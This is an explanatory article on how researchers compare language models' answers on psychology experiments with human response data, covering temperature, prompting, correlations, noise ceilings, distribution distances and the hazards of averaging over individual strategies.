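# Testing whether language models reason like human learners: what correlations with human response data can and cannot show

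## What is compared when a model takes a psychology experiment

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since 2022, psychologists and AI researchers have been giving these models experiments first run on people, such as logic puzzles, gambles, short stories that end in a moral question, and analogies written for schoolchildren. They then compare the model's answers with the human answers. Sometimes the two agree closely, which can make it seem that the model reasons the way people do.

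Psychologists call a single question like "horse is to stable as chicken is to ...?" an item. Older children and adults tend to answer "chicken coop", because they notice that a horse lives in a stable and look for the place where a chicken lives. A four-year-old may well say "egg", because chickens and eggs go together, without considering the horse. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* to introduce a comparison of models with Dutch schoolchildren.

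### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science. The model computes a score for every token on the list based on the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding procedure picks one token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

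The scores come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. They then train it further on instructions paired with good responses. Without that second step, a model given the chicken question might write another quiz question instead of answering.

The usual formula for the probabilities is

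$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is a setting called temperature, which the experimenter can often choose. Suppose, to keep things small, that only three words could follow the chicken question, and that their scores are 2 for "coop", 1 for "egg" and 0 for "tractor". At $T = 1$ the probabilities come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.5$ "coop" rises to 87% and "egg" drops to 12%. At $T = 2$ "coop" falls to 51% and "egg" climbs to 31%. At a temperature of zero the decoder always takes the highest score, so the answer is "coop" every time.

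The scores are the same in all four cases. The share of "egg" answers therefore depends partly on a setting that has no counterpart in a child. An experimenter could adjust that setting until the model's share came closer to the children's, without changing what the model had learned.

At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain why in *The Token Not Taken*. The decoder draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, so a run repeats exactly if the experimenter fixes the generator's state, the model, the prompt, the settings and the numerical environment. Commercial services seldom allow that much control. The provider may update the model, or batch the request with different requests, which can shift the probabilities slightly before sampling. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they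 answer, and each token in those steps influences the tokens that follow, so two runs that first differ at the fifth word can end in different answers.

Researchers commonly give a model the same item many times and treat the runs as a group of participants. But the runs all come from one system, while the children in a study differ in vocabulary and patience, and each usually answers an item once. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, a large collection of psychology experiments for testing models, sampled four models at a temperature of 1 and found that their answers to an item varied less than people's did. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, and Claude Opus showed 10%.

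### Turning an experiment into a prompt

An experiment on people consists of instructions, materials, and a way to respond, such as a button or a slider. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls*, divide the process of comparing a model with people on such an experiment into three stages. The researcher adapts the materials to a form the model can process, then adopts a linking hypothesis (a rule for matching model outputs to human measurements), and finally computes how well the two sets of measurements fit.

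The linking hypothesis is nearly a formality for a multiple-choice analogy. The children in Johnson and colleagues' study saw each analogy on a learning website with five possible answers. Most of the models got the same analogy as a line of text, followed by the five options in random order and a request to choose one. Two older models could not follow such instructions, so the researchers put each option into the blank in turn and counted the most probable completion as the model's choice. "The model's answer" therefore means what the model wrote in the first procedure and the sentence it rated most probable in the second.

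A fuller prompt, like the one Wu and colleagues use, begins by stating that the model is a participant in a cognitive science experiment. It then gives the original instructions, the item, the response options, and a template for the reply so that software can extract the answer.

People usually solve many items in a row and may carry something over from one to the next, whereas a model can be given each item without the earlier ones. When Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 on analogies for *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they kept earlier problems in the prompt to imitate the human situation. When a model ignores the answer options, a researcher can discard the reply, run the item again or record it as "other", and each choice gives slightly different results. Shah and Varma mention a model that, when asked to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical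 sentence, responded with a remark about clear communication being fundamental for safety.

### Answer keys and human answers

AI developers mostly test models with capability benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right. If the correct answer is "chicken coop", a model gets a point for that answer and no points for either "egg" or "tractor".

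A cognitive-science experiment compares a model's answers with people's answers, including their mistakes. A child's wrong answer interests a developmental psychologist because it suggests how the child went about the problem. Researchers choose the items and conditions so that rival theories of thinking predict different patterns of answers. Many experiments have no answer key, such as one that asks how much blame a driver deserves when two drivers caused an accident. If most seven-year-olds get an item wrong, a model that gets it right does well by a benchmark's standard but matches the children poorly on that item.

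To compare patterns, researchers first sort the answers into response types. A response type is a class of answers that a theory of the task treats as alike. The chicken item needs three:

- **Relational**: "coop", "chicken coop", "henhouse", anything that stands to the chicken as the stable stands to the horse.
- **Associative**: "egg", "feathers", and other words that go with chickens but ignore the horse and the stable.
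- **Other**: "tractor", "don't know", an empty reply.

The sorting involves judgement. "Farm" could count as relational because chickens live on farms, but the word also often appears near "chicken". The coder has to decide how to classify it, preferably before seeing which choice brings the model closer to the children.

The next step is to count the answers of each type. If $n_r$ of $N$ answers belong to type $r$, the response proportion for that type is $n_r / N$, and the proportions across all types add up to one. For example, if 100 children answer the chicken item, 60 relationally, 30 by association and 10 in some other way, their response proportions are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If 100 runs of a model produce 58, 31 and 11 answers of the same types, most people would call that a close behavioural match. A behavioural match means that human and model answers agree on a stated measure, regardless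 of how either was produced. Researchers can also calculate response proportions for a whole test by pooling the answers to all its items.

For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 trick problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of sums that look easier than they are. One problem describes a colony of bats that keeps doubling in size and fills a cave in 60 days, then asks when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, half of 60, but the right answer is 59. They sorted responses from people and a series of OpenAI's models as correct, intuitive (the tempting mistake) or atypical (any other mistake). The table gives the proportions for people and three of the models, with the remainder in the atypical row.

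| Response type | People | GPT-3 (davinci-003) | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 5% | 59% | 96% |
| Intuitive | 55% | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Atypical | 7% | 15% | 26% | 4% |

ChatGPT-4 scores highest against the answer key and GPT-3 lowest, but the order reverses when the models are ranked by closeness to people. The gaps between each model's column and the human column add up to 66 percentage points for GPT-3, 80 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 116 for ChatGPT-4. Even GPT-3 is not very close to people, since it gave the tempting wrong answer far more often than they did.

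Hagendorff and colleagues describe the older models' pattern as human-like "system 1" thinking, psychologists' term for fast, automatic judgement as opposed to slow deliberation, though they write that they do not mean to equate human and artificial processes. The response proportions alone would not have been enough to justify the label. Their case rests partly on how the models work, since a model that answers "30 days" immediately has written no intermediate steps in which to deliberate.

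### GPT-3 and the psychology vignettes

The practice became popular with *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), which had circulated as a preprint since June 2022. The review *Language models and psychological sciences* calls it the first systematic use of cognitive psychology's methods on language models. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, credit it with leading others to adopt the approach.

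Binz and Schulz took twelve vignettes, which are short scenarios with a question, from well-known experiments and gave them to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They set the temperature to zero so that the model would always give the same answer to a vignette. In the best-known vignette, Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The combination cannot be more likely than one of its parts, yet people tend to choose the combination, and so did GPT-3.

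GPT-3 got six of the twelve vignettes right, and the researchers classed all twelve answers as human-like. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an answer counted as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make, and few answers would fail that test. For example, GPT-3's correct answer to a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over counted as human-like, although most people get the puzzle wrong. GPT-3 also gave only one answer per vignette, so there were no proportions to compare with those of human participants. The score of twelve out of twelve therefore shows only that GPT-3 gave no answer a person would find bizarre.

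Binz and Schulz concluded from this evidence that GPT-3 could not pass for a human participant. The vignettes are famous, so GPT-3's training data may have included them or close variants. Researchers use the term contamination when a model's training data includes a test or the human results on it. GPT-3's answers were also fragile. When the researchers listed the same four cards in a different order, GPT-3 picked a wrong pair. In another vignette, 15% of the cabs in a city were blue and 85% were green, but GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%.

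"Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3" then tested the model on tasks newly generated by a program, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles. GPT-3 chose better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of the six biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had documented in human choices. Models have improved greatly since then, but researchers still use much the same method.

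### Ability, prediction and explanation

Researchers run these comparisons for different reasons, and a result that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

Some researchers want to measure a model's ability. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 four sets of verbal analogies for which human data existed, and on two of them it matched or outperformed American participants whom earlier researchers had recruited online. In this kind of comparison, the human score is a benchmark, and the model doesn't need to fail on the same problems as people.

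Other researchers want to predict how people will behave. A model that forecasts participants' answers could help a psychologist try out an experiment before paying anyone to take part. Such a model has to match people's errors as well, but it can use any mechanism, meaning the representations and steps that produce an answer. Shah and Varma rank prediction above explanation, and argue that researchers can use a model to predict behaviour if its performance profile matches the human one.

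The most ambitious aim is to use the model as a theory of how people think. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a methodological guide, distinguishes this use from having a model play the role of a participant. For the model to explain human thought, its steps must correspond to a person's. On the usual account, a person who solves the chicken item works out how horse and stable are related, applies that relation to chicken and checks the result. A model might reach "coop" by those steps, or it might write "coop" because the word often follows "chicken", and the answer would be the same either way.

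Prediction can easily be mistaken for explanation because the same numbers are cited for both. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" as one of its six. The inference is that if a model's response proportions match the human ones, its reasoning also matches human reasoning. It is harder to say whether this is always a fallacy, or whether a close enough match on well-chosen items can provide some evidence of similar reasoning.

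## What a correlation between response proportions measures

To argue about what a close match shows, researchers first need a number for how close it is, and they often use a correlation. Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, expresses how well two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Let $h_i$ be the human value for data point $i$, such as the share of children who answered an analogy relationally, and let $m_i$ be the model's value. Then

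$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \; \sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the averages of the two lists. The result lies between −1, when one list falls in exact step as the other rises, and 1, when the two rise in exact step.

The formula for $r$ subtracts each list's average from its values and divides out the list's spread. So adding the same amount to all of the model's values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change $r$. Suppose people solve three items 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and a model solves them 30%, 25% and 20% of the time. Then $r$ is exactly 1, although the model usually fails on items that people find easy.

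Many papers report $R^2$ instead. Legates and McCabe, in *Evaluating "Goodness-of-Fit" Measures*, define it as the square of Pearson's $r$ and interpret it as the proportion of the variance in the observed data that a model can explain. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that perfectly reverses the human pattern also has an $R^2$ of 1. Some researchers use the same symbol for one minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the variance of the human data. Unlike the squared correlation, this quantity falls when the model's level or scale is wrong, so readers have to check which $R^2$ a paper reports.

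Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank in its own list and computes $r$ on the ranks. A model that puts the items in the same order as people do therefore gets a 1, however far its proportions are from theirs.

### Worked examples

Suppose people's answers to a set of analogies are 70% relational, 25% associative and 5% other, and a model's are 50%, 35% and 15%. Both lists average 33.3, as any three percentages that add up to 100 must. The human values differ from that average by 36.7, −8.3 and −28.3, and the model's by 16.7, 1.7 and −18.3. Multiplying the pairs and adding them gives 1,117. The squared differences add up to 2,217 for people and 617 for the model, so

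$$r = \frac{1117}{\sqrt{2217 \times 617}} \approx 0.96$$

The rank correlation is 1, but the model gives "other" answers three times as often as people do. Its proportions are only about half as far from an even three-way split as the human ones, and that kind of flattening does not lower $r$. If they were exactly half as far, at about 52%, 29% and 19%, $r$ would be exactly 1, even though the model would give nearly four times as many "other" answers as people do. Raising a model's temperature flattens its proportions in much the same way.

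Three data points are also very few. If a model puts the three response types in the same order as people do, $r$ is at least 0.5, whatever the proportions are. Most systems that can do analogies at all will give relational answers more often than they answer "tractor", and that alone is enough to produce a respectable correlation.

More items do not necessarily help. Take six items, three easy and three hard, with these shares of correct answers:

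| | Easy A | Easy B | Easy C | Hard A | Hard B | Hard C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Model | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Both rows average 0.65. The products of the differences from that average add up to 0.23, and the squared differences add up to 0.25 in each row, so $r$ is 0.92. But within the easy items $r$ is −1, and the same is true within the hard items. The gap between easy and hard items adds 0.24 to the sum of products, while the reversed order within each group subtracts only 0.01 in total. If the hard items are hard because they use rare words, any system that has trouble with rare words will get a high $r$, and that result won't help a psychologist explain why people find Hard C harder than Hard A. The rank correlation is lower, at 0.54, which is at least a sign that the order of the items differs between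 the rows.

Vision researchers have met this problem in real data. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, showed 1,472 people pictures for a tenth of a second each, asked which of two objects they had seen, and gave the same task to neural networks built to recognise images. The networks predicted well which objects people would confuse. To remove differences in difficulty between objects, the researchers then subtracted from each picture's score the average for all pictures of the same object. Every network they tested diverged from people on the remaining differences between pictures. Applying the same subtraction to the six items above would change $r$ from 0.92 to −1.

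The correlation also depends on what the researcher counts as a data point. Suppose three items have two options each. People choose the right option 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the model chooses it 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If the researcher enters only the right option for each item, the correlation is −1. If the researcher enters both options, the human list becomes 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, the model's becomes 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, and $r$ rises to 0.86.

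The wrong options add no information, since each one's proportion is one minus the right option's. Including them raises $r$ because both people and the model choose right options more often than wrong ones. A model that was right 80% of the time on every item, regardless of difficulty, would score even higher, at 0.96. For multiple-choice experiments, Wu and colleagues count every option as a data point. That makes sense when no option is correct and the finding is the share choosing each one, but if there is a correct option, part of the resulting correlation reflects only accuracy.

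### A wrong model can correlate better than the right one

*The Devil Rides Again* (Birnbaum, 1973) showed that the better of two rival models need not have the higher $r$. Psychologists at the time were studying how people combine two cues into one judgement, such as income and interesting work when they rate a job. In an additive model each cue contributes its own amount, whereas in a multiplicative model the effect of one cue depends on the level of the other. Researchers fitted both models to each person's ratings and took the one with the higher correlation as the better description of how that person judged. In one study the multiplicative model had the higher correlation for 32 of 37 people, and in another the additive model did for all 29 clinicians.

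Birnbaum made up two sets of ratings without any random error, one by a multiplicative rule and one by an additive rule, and fitted both models to both sets. Each model had three adjustable constants. The correlations came out as follows:

| Rule behind the ratings | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.930 | 0.899 |
| Additive | 0.933 | 0.998 |

The wrong model fits better both times because of the units of the cues. In the additive set, the cues took the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each doubling of either cue raised the rating by one point. The effects of the two cues add, but the additive model, as researchers usually fitted it, also assumes that the rating rises in a straight line with the raw values. The multiplicative model uses logarithms, which turn doublings into equal steps, so it fits almost perfectly for a reason unrelated to how the cues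 combine.

Plotting the ratings against one cue, with a separate curve for each level of the other, would have shown which model was right. Additive ratings give parallel curves, while these multiplicative ratings give curves that cross. Birnbaum's remedy was to test such features directly. Rank correlation would not have helped, because on the additive ratings it would have made the wrong model's fit look even better.

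People who test language models can also choose whether to use a model's probability for an answer, the logarithm of that probability, or the share of runs that produced the answer. This choice can change which of two models correlates better with human responses.

*Nice Graphs, Good R2, but Still a Poor Fit?*, by Taatgen and van Rijn, describes a similar case, in which 16 students repeatedly reproduced a short and a long time interval while the target for the long one shifted. The researchers compared two versions of a memory-based model of timing. Version A beat version B on three of four measures of fit and roughly tied on the fourth. Then they examined what each new estimate depended on. After hearing that a short interval had been too short, students lengthened the next one by 110 milliseconds, version B by 170 and version A by 487. The students' estimates also depended on their own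 previous estimates, while version A's hardly did. Taatgen and van Rijn had tuned version B to reproduce these effects, so its closer match to them was expected. But version A had the better $R^2$ even though it was plainly wrong about how people responded to feedback.

### The human ceiling

Even a perfect model would not reach an $r$ of 1, because the human proportions are estimates from a limited number of people. Another 30 children would give slightly different proportions. Researchers therefore compute a human ceiling, the agreement between one group of people and another, and use it as the upper reference for a model's fit.

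Usually there is only one group, so they split it. They divide the participants at random into halves, compute the response proportions for every item in each half, and correlate the halves across items. They repeat this for many random splits and average the results to get the split-half reliability. Half the people give noisier proportions than all of them, so this figure is too low for the full sample. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects it:

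$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

The Spearman-Brown correction raises a split-half correlation of 0.80 to 1.60/1.80, or 0.89. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models describe the meaning of words, used 1,000 such splits on the percentages of human answers in each category. With about 30 people per word, the ceiling for 235 abstract words was 0.924.

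The 0.89 is the correlation to expect between this group and a second group of the same size. A model can exceed it without being more humanlike than the second group, because both groups' responses carry sampling noise, whereas a model's prediction may carry almost none. A noise-free prediction could reach the square root of the reliability, here 0.94. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions? (2026)*, one model's predictions of how far answers to each question differed by ideology correlated at 0.47 with half of the human sample, while the two halves of the sample correlated at only 0.35. The model was still below the 0.59 that a noise-free prediction could reach, which is the square root of 0.35.

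"Human ceiling" can also mean how well a single rater agrees with the consensus. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. A single rater's scores correlated with the consensus at 0.62. But because the consensus averages so many raters, it contains very little noise, and a perfect prediction could have reached 0.99. Uehara's automated scorer reached 0.82, well above the single-rater correlation but well below the highest achievable one.

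Instead of showing the ceiling next to the raw correlation, a researcher can divide by it. The noise-corrected correlation that Rajalingham and colleagues used is

$$\tilde r = \frac{r(m,h)}{\sqrt{r(m,m)\; r(h,h)}}$$

where $r(m,h)$ is the correlation between model and people, $r(h,h)$ is the correlation between two halves of the human data, and $r(m,m)$ is the same for two halves of the model's data. If these are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, the corrected value is 0.71. Rajalingham and colleagues reasoned that no model should have to predict variation that does not repeat from one half to the next. They computed all three correlations on half-sized data, so they had no need of the Spearman-Brown step.

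*Measured or Real?* (2026) lists the conditions for the correction, including that the noise must average out to zero for every item and that the errors on the two sides must be independent. It also shows that the method breaks down when reliability is near zero. Suppose the raw correlation is 0.15 and the model has no noise. If the estimated human reliability is 0.09, the corrected value is 0.50, and if it is 0.04, the corrected value is 0.75, so a small error in the estimate can make a mediocre model look good. Corrected values can even exceed 1. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* reports a median corrected correlation of 1.01 between different people's responses in one brain region.

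It is safer to report the raw correlation alongside the correlation between human participants. *Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports both for neural networks on memory tasks, where the best models accounted for 64% of the consistency between human participants.

A ceiling also helps interpret the model's correlation of 0.96 in the analogy example. If 100 people answered 70/25/5, two halves of the group might answer 72/22/6 and 68/28/4, which correlate at 0.99. The model's 0.96 is less impressive against that ceiling, but it is hard to say how much less because so much of the scale between 0.5 and 0.96 is unused.

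### Distances between distributions

A distance measure compares the proportions themselves. The simplest, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Between 70/25/5 and 50/35/15, it is 0.20, so a fifth of the model's answers would have to change type to match people's proportions.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is more common. It compares each distribution with the midpoint between the two. If $p$ holds the human proportions, $q$ the model's, and $m$ their average, then

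$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_r p_r \log_2 \frac{p_r}{m_r} + \tfrac12 \sum_r q_r \log_2 \frac{q_r}{m_r}$$

As *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes, the divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answers. In the analogy example, the midpoint is 60/30/10 and the divergence is about 0.04.

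Few readers will know whether a distance of 0.04 is small, so distances need reference points as much as correlations do. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) gives two for the divergence of 0.39 it found between labels from a group of models and labels from people. Two groups of people differed by 0.35, and randomised model labels differed from the human ones by 0.69, so the models were nearly as close to people as people were to each other.

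Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the answers as unordered categories. That suits relational, associative and other, but it doesn't suit a seven-point scale of blame. If everyone chooses 4, a model that always chooses 5 and a model that always chooses 7 both get the maximum divergence of 1. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability one would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for ordered survey answers and gives the formula

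$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_k \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the share of human answers at or below point $k$, and $F_Q(k)$ is the model's. The model that always answers 5 is now at a distance of 1, and the model that always answers 7 is at a distance of 3. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) goes on to divide the gap into a difference in averages and a difference in spread. This is helpful with language models, since a model can have the right average while giving nearly the same answer on every run.

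Distances reflect the excess of "other" answers, which $r$ does not. But on the six easy and hard items, every distance is small because the model's accuracy is always within ten percentage points of human accuracy, even though the model reverses the human order within each group. And if a researcher pools the items before computing the distance, a model could give its relational answers on all the wrong items and still get a distance of 0.

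### Log-likelihood

Log-likelihood starts from the answers people gave and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to them. If $n_r$ people gave an answer of type $r$, it is

$$L = \sum_r n_r \ln q_r$$

If 100 people split 70/25/5 across three answers and a model gives those answers probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, $L$ is about −84. A model that matched the human proportions exactly would get about −75. The geometric average of the probabilities the first model gave to people's actual answers is 43%, and the highest possible is 47%.

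The measure also works for one person's single choice, where there are no proportions to correlate. However, it has no natural scale, because the best possible value depends on how predictable people are on the task. Researchers therefore normally report the gain over a simpler model. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), for example, measures how much better a statistical model predicts people's reading times when it includes a language model's word probabilities.

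Log-likelihood is also very sensitive to rare answers. Suppose another model answers 74/26/0. Its total variation distance from people is only 0.05, against 0.20 for the model at 50/35/15. But its log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it gave zero probability to an answer that five people chose. Researchers avoid this by adding a small amount to every probability, but the size of that amount affects the result.

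### People's word completions

Research on reading shows how much a sizeable correlation can leave out. Psychologists give people an unfinished sentence, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a ...", and count how many supply each word. "Hive" is the most common answer, followed by "swarm". The share of people who give a word is a response proportion, with each word treated as its own response type. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so these probabilities are easy to correlate with the human proportions. Many researchers go further and use a model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, to estimate how much effort a word takes to read.

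*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models, Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, with human completions of 3,085 sentences. Pythia did best, with a rank correlation of 0.452 and a Pearson correlation of 0.425. The agreement came mainly from words that many people had supplied. For less probable words, it was weaker and varied a good deal from one word to the next. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may be noise in the human data, since it is hard to tell a 1% word from a 2% word with a hundred or so participants. But people gave about 52,000 different completions, roughly 17 per sentence, so most of the different completions to be explained are less probable words.

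Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, tested a larger version of Pythia on the same sentences and got a Pearson correlation of 0.49. On average, the model's probabilities were reasonably close to the human proportions for words that 1% or 100% of people had supplied, but too low in between. Words that three-quarters of people had supplied, for example, received a probability of only about 0.25. The correlation does not show where on this scale the model's probabilities are too low.

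Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also found that Pythia's and GPT-2's probabilities correlated with each other at 0.92. They then examined each model's provisional predictions at every layer, or successive stage of computation. In Pythia, the probability of people's words rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 it changed sharply at the very end. If two models can produce such similar outputs in such different ways, a correlation of 0.45 between a model and people is weak evidence about how people produce their responses.

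Their most awkward example is a collection of reading times cited by more than 120 papers. In its original release, the times were misaligned with the text by one word. Researchers had therefore been correlating a model's surprisal at one word with the time people spent on the word next to it, and had still been getting successful fits.

### When a correlation is enough

Correlation remains popular for good reasons. It takes one line of code, most readers know roughly what 0.3 and 0.9 look like, and the correction for noise is over a century old. It also works for measures in different units, such as reading times in milliseconds and surprisal in bits, where we can't subtract one from the other or measure how far apart their distributions are. If the hypothesis is only that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal, a correlation tests it directly.

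For some purposes, the level of the model's response proportions doesn't matter. A teacher who wants to arrange 50 new analogies from easy to hard can use a model that gets each one right 20 percentage points more often than the children do. A survey designer who wants to know which draft questions will most divide respondents needs only a ranking of the questions.

A correlation over many single trials can also be a stricter test than people often assume. Bai and colleagues found that, across models, their trial-by-trial correlation with people was only loosely related to accuracy (0.48) but closely related to error consistency (0.94), which measures whether a model and a person fail on the same trials. A model could not score high on their test just by being good at the task, though it nearly can when responses are pooled into three types.

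## How group averages conceal individual strategies

Pooling answers across people can also hide how each person answered. Suppose 100 people solve a set of analogies, each with one relational and one associative answer. Sixty people always choose the relational answer, and forty always choose the associative one. A model chooses the relational answer with probability 0.6 on every item. Over enough runs, its response proportions will match the human ones on every item, so any measure of the distance between the two distributions will be zero.

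The people and the model still behave differently. Each person has a strategy, meaning a procedure applied across items, while the model switches between the two answers at random. A researcher can detect this by checking whether two answers from the same respondent are of the same type. People's answers always match. The model's answers match 52% of the time, because both are relational with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both are associative with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. On a ten-item test, every person gives either ten relational answers or none. About 90% of the model's runs give between four and eight, and only 0.6% give ten.

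Most real groups probably lie somewhere in between. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ answers any given item relationally, and let $\mu$ be the average of these probabilities. If a person's answers are otherwise independent, the chance that two of them match, averaged over people, is

$$P(\text{same type}) = \mu^2 + (1-\mu)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The response proportions determine $\mu$, but not the variance between people. With $\mu$ at 0.6, the variance can be anything from 0, when everyone answers relationally 60% of the time like the model, to 0.24, when each person always gives one type of answer. If half the people answer relationally 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, the variance is 0.04 and two answers from the same person match 60% of the time. Testing more people would not distinguish these groups, because they all have the same proportions. The researcher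 needs to know which answers came from the same person, and a paper that publishes only the proportions for each item omits that information.

### Learning curves that no learner follows

Psychologists encountered this problem when they averaged learning curves. In *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956), William Estes warned that many different sets of individual curves could produce the same average curve. Topsever notes in a University of Stirling thesis that researchers who draw conclusions from group results tacitly assume that everyone has the same psychological mechanism and that people differ only in degree.

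The textbook chapter *Combining information from multiple participants* illustrates the problem with simulated learners who practise a task for 120 trials. Each learner performs at chance, 50% correct, until a sudden insight, and then improves quickly. The timing of the insight varies a great deal between learners, but the speed of improvement hardly varies. If ten learners jumped straight from 50% to 100%, one after every ten trials, the group average would climb five points at a time and pass through 75%, a level at which no learner ever performed. A model that improved gradually would match this average well but resemble none of the ten learners.

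Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve. On an exponential learning curve, errors fall by the same percentage on every trial, whereas on a power curve the percentage shrinks with practice. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes a dispute in which some researchers found power curves and others found exponential curves for individual people. Both findings can be right, because averages of many kinds of individual curve tend to look like power curves. Suppose two learners start with the same number of errors, and one's errors fall by 50% on each trial while the other's fall by 10%. Their average error falls by 30% on the first trial but by only about 10% on the tenth, although each learner's own percentage stays the same.

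Estes wanted psychologists to keep using averages. He recommended working out what average curve a theory of individual learning implies, then testing the group data against that curve.

### Children's addition

People can also switch strategies from one item to the next, in which case averaging over a single person's answers can mislead. Robert Siegler showed this for simple sums. For about 15 years, psychologists had widely accepted that first- and second-graders add by the "min" strategy, starting at the larger number and counting up by the smaller. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". If children add this way, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, because it sets how many steps they count.

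Researchers had good data for this. In *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts*, for instance, children solved the same problems on three days, and the analysis used times from the third day, when they knew the procedure well. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes the same linear pattern in solution times for groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education.

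Siegler nevertheless concluded that the min model was wrong. For *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), he timed children from kindergarten to second grade and asked them how they had solved each problem. When he averaged the times over all trials, he got the usual straight line. But the children reported five strategies, including counting from one and recalling the answer from memory. Most children reported at least three, and the group reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

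The solution times supported the children's reports. On trials where children said they had used the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times. For each of the other strategies, it explained less than 40%. But children's reports are not always reliable. In a later experiment by Siegler and Eric Jenkins, some four- and five-year-olds said they had counted from one even though they had audibly started at the larger number.

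A strategy that children use on only some trials can produce the straight line. Suppose children count up on half the trials, taking two seconds plus one second per step, and recall the answer in one second on the rest. If the smaller number is $n$, the average time is $0.5(2+n) + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5 + 0.5n$ seconds. This is a straight line, so the correlation between average time and the smaller number is 1, even though children recalled the answer without counting on half the trials.

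In the analogy example, a low rate of matching answers does not by itself distinguish the model from a child, because a child who switches strategies could also give two answers of the same type only 52% of the time. But Siegler's children did not switch at random. Kindergartners and first-graders used the min strategy considerably more often on 9 + 1, where it saves nine of the ten counts, than on 5 + 5, where it saves only half. A researcher who suspects that a model switches strategies as children do can check whether it switches on the same items.

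### Classifying each child on the balance scale

Siegler had already developed a method in the 1970s that needs only the answers. A child looks at a balance scale with four evenly spaced pegs on each side and some weights on the pegs, and predicts whether the left side will go down, the right side will go down, or the scale will balance. The method works as follows:

1. Write down the rules that a child might follow. Siegler proposed four. The simplest is to compare only the weights. Under the next, the child compares the distances from the centre as well, but only when the weights are equal. Under the third, the child always considers both, and guesses when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. The last rule is the correct one, which is to multiply weight by distance on each side.
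2. Construct types of item on which the rules lead to different answers.
3. Give each child several items of every type.
4. Compare the child's whole set of answers with the set that each rule predicts. If nearly all the answers fit one rule, assign the child to that rule. Otherwise, leave the child unclassified.

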